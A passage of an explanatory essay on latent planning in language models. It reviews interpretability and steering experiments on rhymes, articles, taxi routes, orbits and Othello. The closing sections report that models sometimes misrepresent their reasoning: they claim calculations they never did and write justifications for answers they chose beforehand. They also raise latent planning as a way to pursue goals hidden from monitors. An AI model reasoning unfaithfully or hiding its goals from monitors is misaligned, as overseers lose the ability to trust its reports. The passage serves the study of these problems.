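In the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose an article, and they activated other features that promoted "an". The researchers set features like these to zero in examples that a model had got right, and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong. The first change made the correct "an" less likely and the second made it much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". Hanna and Ameisen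 suggest that the noun matters mainly when a model has to use the less common article. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't improve the results.

A feature for "accountant" might promote "an" directly, through a simple association between the two words. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the changes while holding all the other features fixed, and the effects were much weaker. The noun's feature therefore seems to affect the article largely through intermediate features. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but this is less plausible for "is 1 dog", where they found the same pattern.

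A Spanish version, in which the noun's gender determines whether the article is "el" or "la", worked less well. The models had few features for the planned noun, and changing those had little effect.

These experiments are good evidence that the largest model meets both conditions, but the plan covers only one word past the next. The mechanism also isn't general, since a model that uses the noun to choose "an" may not use it to choose a Spanish article.

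### Couplets without much planning

Hanna and Ameisen asked Qwen-3 models to complete 985 couplets, and the results differed from Claude's. The largest model found an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, certain features directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then retrieved the rhyming sound and used it to choose the last word.

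The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, so these features meet the first condition. To test the second condition, the researchers removed the last word from the line a model wrote under this change and from the line it wrote normally. The model then completed both lines while the researchers still steered it towards the new rhyme. If the earlier words of the changed line had led up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often there, but it did so about equally often in both lines.

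The models showed a few signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen inserted features like this into simple stories, the larger models more often produced whole phrases that led up to the word.

They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan. A model predicts each token of an existing text and then receives the correct one, whatever it predicted. Even if it would have written "a", it gets "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on text that the model writes itself should create more pressure to plan. This hypothesis is a reason not to assume that models trained more heavily in this way plan as little as Qwen-3.

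### Evidence from other open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. Instead of using a transcoder, they recorded a model's activity at the end of lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and calculated

steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for the new rhyme − average activity for the old rhyme)

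Maar and colleagues added this vector at a single token, such as the last word of the first line. Before steering, one Gemma model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Researchers tested for backward planning by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply a new last word. If the remaining words led up to the rhyme, the model should often have produced the same rhyme without seeing the first line. Every model did so more often than chance, and the results for steered lines were generally similar to those for ordinary ones.

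Maar and colleagues probably disagree with Hanna and Ameisen partly because their tests differ. A line can pass Maar and colleagues' test even if only its last few words prepare for the rhyme, as "golden" prepares for "light". In one Gemma model, the parts that carried the rhyme forward usually had a significant effect only towards the end of the line, which resembles the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen also found. Hanna and Ameisen's test may be too strict, because pushing the model towards the new rhyme during the test could hide any help from the words already written.

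Maar and colleagues also steered models at the end of a question, away from an answer such as "eye" and towards one such as "heart". This changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models. The evidence that models plan the word after next is therefore stronger than the evidence that they plan a whole line.

### Where the rhyme is stored

Ma and Rui (2026) show in *Where's the Plan?* that a probe can be misleading. They looked at the newline, where Lindsey and colleagues had found "rabbit", for information about the future rhyme. In the largest Qwen, Llama and Gemma models they tested, a probe predicted the rhyme much better from the newline than from tokens in the second line.

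Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the newline with activity from a prompt that ended in a different word. For example, they replaced activity from a line ending in "fright" with activity from one ending in "fear". In a separate test, they made the replacement at the rhyme word itself. When they replaced the activity in all layers at once, the second line took the new rhyme this often:

| Model | Replacement at the rhyme word | Replacement at the newline |
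|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the newline. The other models relied on the rhyme word in the first line, although a probe could find the rhyme at the newline in them too. In Gemma-3-27B, just five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between Gemma-3-27B and the rest is large.

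Even Gemma-3-27B's result concerns only forward planning. Ma and Rui measured whether the last word took the new rhyme, but did not measure whether the earlier words led up to that word. The newline might contain a copy of the rhyming sound that the model uses only when it reaches the last word.

Jacopin asked how small a network can be and still commit to a rhyme early. He studied Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16. In one test, the Gemma model supplied the last word of a verse whose final line began "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and inserted a feature for "around" at each token in turn. This raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46% when he inserted the feature at the last token of the prompt, but had almost no effect when he inserted it at any other token.

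But the last token of the prompt comes immediately before the rhyme word, so the model has no words left in which to prepare for it. This isn't latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's definition. In a correction of July 2026, Jacopin reports that the same change at the newline has no effect in either model. By "early" he means early in the network's layers, not early in the line. The model chooses a word partway through its layers, and later layers don't change it.

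He also found that possible rhymes appeared in the middle layers of both models, but lasted to the output only in the deeper one. He suggested that about 16 layers are enough to search for a rhyme, but that committing to one takes more. He calls this a hypothesis because the two models also differ in their training and design. Comparing models that differed only in depth would be a much better test.

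### Choosing a goal without comparing outcomes

A word that shapes the words before it is a goal, but a system can pursue a goal without comparing it with alternatives. The best candidate for a comparison is when Claude's features for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active. When researchers suppress one, the other takes over, so the two endings seem to compete. But the model might favor "rabbit" just because the first line mentions a carrot. The experiment doesn't show that the model works out how a line with each ending would go and chooses the better one.

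It is also unclear whether the model represents what its next words would lead to. The features for "rabbit" make a comparison such as "like a" more likely. The model may have worked out that "like a" would let the line end naturally with "rabbit", or it may have learned a link from "rabbit" to the kinds of words that usually come before it. Such a link would be like the part of the brain that issues motor commands, not like a forward model. The Sokoban evidence goes further because researchers traced the weights that extend and stop the routes.

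Claude's choice of "rabbit" fits Bratman's sense of a plan better, since the model has settled on an end that guides its choice of means. Showing that the model plans by weighing outcomes would need further evidence. For example, researchers could weaken the features that help the model write comparisons, such as similes, without changing the features for "rabbit" and "habit". If the model works out how it would reach each ending, the "habit" features should become stronger at the newline, before the line begins. If it picks the ending first, it should still choose "rabbit" and then write a more awkward line. The test would work only if "rabbit" is hard to reach without a comparison, so it would need many different couplets.

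### Taxi routes without a coherent map

Another way to look for an internal model is to train a network on sequences from a world whose structure we know. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) used routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each route as a list of directions, such as "east" and "north", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. The transformers were not trained on the street map itself, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street.

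The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were possible, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activity seemed to encode the taxi's current location. These results could suggest that the networks had learned the map.

Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four that continues until the board is full to explain why legal next steps are weak evidence of an internal model. Suppose the board has seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random doesn't track where the pieces are, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because every column is a legal choice until one fills up. Two positions may also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible many moves later.

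They therefore tested longer continuations in two ways:

- If two routes reach the same intersection, the network should allow the same continuations after both. For example, going east and then north may lead to the same corner as going north and then east. A network that allows a certain series of turns after one route but not the other is treating that corner as two places.
- If two routes reach different intersections, the network should distinguish the continuations that are possible from one but not from the other.

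By these measures, the networks were far from having learned the street map. The map that the researchers reconstructed from a network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. The networks' route-finding also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours, whereas Tolman's rats tended to pick a suitable detour when a barrier blocked their usual path.

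Requiring a coherent map is a strict test, because a system can plan with a model that is wrong in many places, as MuZero may do, provided the mistakes don't affect its choices. Here the mistakes did affect them. The networks did poorly after a detour, and a network with a usable map should recover from a wrong turn. The result doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which covers agents that remain competent at a wide range of goals, because these networks were competent only on familiar kinds of routes. They were also trained only on directions, so a general language model trained on text about New York might do better or worse.

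### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

A good predictor can also fail when the task changes. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planets orbiting a sun. It predicted their paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't encountered. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had learned Newton's laws should have extended these examples correctly, but this one's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data set.

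They applied the same idea to the board game Othello, assigning each board a 0 or a 1 at random and training networks on a few examples. A network that based its answers on the board should give the same answer for any two series of moves that produce the same board. The networks instead tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which was all their original task required.

This method measures how a network uses new information, so it can miss some of what the network contains. The orbit network might represent something useful about gravity that the further training didn't draw on. It might also not need gravity, since Kepler could predict orbits from ellipses before Newton explained them with gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and that the reason was unclear.

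The orbit network's failure shows why accurate prediction of one kind of sequence is poor evidence that a system has a model it could use for new goals. The network doesn't choose actions, so it doesn't plan, but a planner that had learned only the shapes of orbits couldn't work out how firing a rocket's engine would change the rocket's path.

### Plans that a model writes out

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer or act, can plan in a way that anyone can read. Suppose one has to book a train and writes, "The 9:00 arrives after the meeting starts. The 8:00 arrives in time." It then books the 8:00. The text contains the expected outcomes of two possible actions before the model has taken either, and the information needed to compare them. Much of this is hard to find in the rhyming experiments.

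Writing also lets a model do more than it can in one pass. Maar and colleagues quote an argument that a system producing each token in constant time cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. But each token a model writes becomes part of its next input, so a longer text gives it more steps and a place to store the results.

The text can serve as part of an internal model, much as the chain of stations does when the Underground program builds it during a search. It is internal only if we count the text as part of the system, which seems reasonable when the model reads it back. The knowledge that produces each sentence is stored outside the text. The train times may come from a website, but the step from a late arrival to a missed meeting comes from the network's weights. If those weights encode the wrong consequences, the plan will be wrong too, even if it is clearly written.

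It is less certain that the text governs the action. Anthropic found different relationships between Claude's written reasoning and its internal activity in three kinds of problem:

- When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active as it wrote.
- When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace.
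- When the researchers gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint to find steps that would lead there.

In the third case, the model writes steps to fit an answer it has already chosen. Maar and colleagues describe this as hidden planning. In a 2023 study they cite, researchers pushed models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote reasoning that justified those answers. A 2025 study they also cite found similar behaviour in reasoning models. So a model may satisfy Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions and still write a plan that misrepresents how it chose its answer.

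These examples show that written reasoning can be misleading, but not how often, and they mostly concern answers to questions. In the train example, researchers could edit the written plan to read "the 8:00 is cancelled" before the model acts. If the model still books the 8:00, the text isn't determining its choice. If it changes its booking, the text can affect the action, but the model might have chosen the 8:00 first and written the original plan to justify it. To test for that, researchers would also have to look inside the model before it starts writing, and check whether changing a representation of "8:00" there changes both the plan and the booking.

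Latent planning matters for AI safety because people can monitor a written plan more easily than a hidden one. Hanna and Ameisen worry that latent planning could let a model pursue a goal without revealing it in its text. They found little complex latent planning in Qwen-3, although the ability grew with model size.

These findings may not hold for newer models. The detailed evidence from inside Claude comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the open models in these studies have at most 70 billion parameters. Anthropic said in 2025 that its method captured only a fraction of a model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result even for a prompt of tens of words, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it acts.
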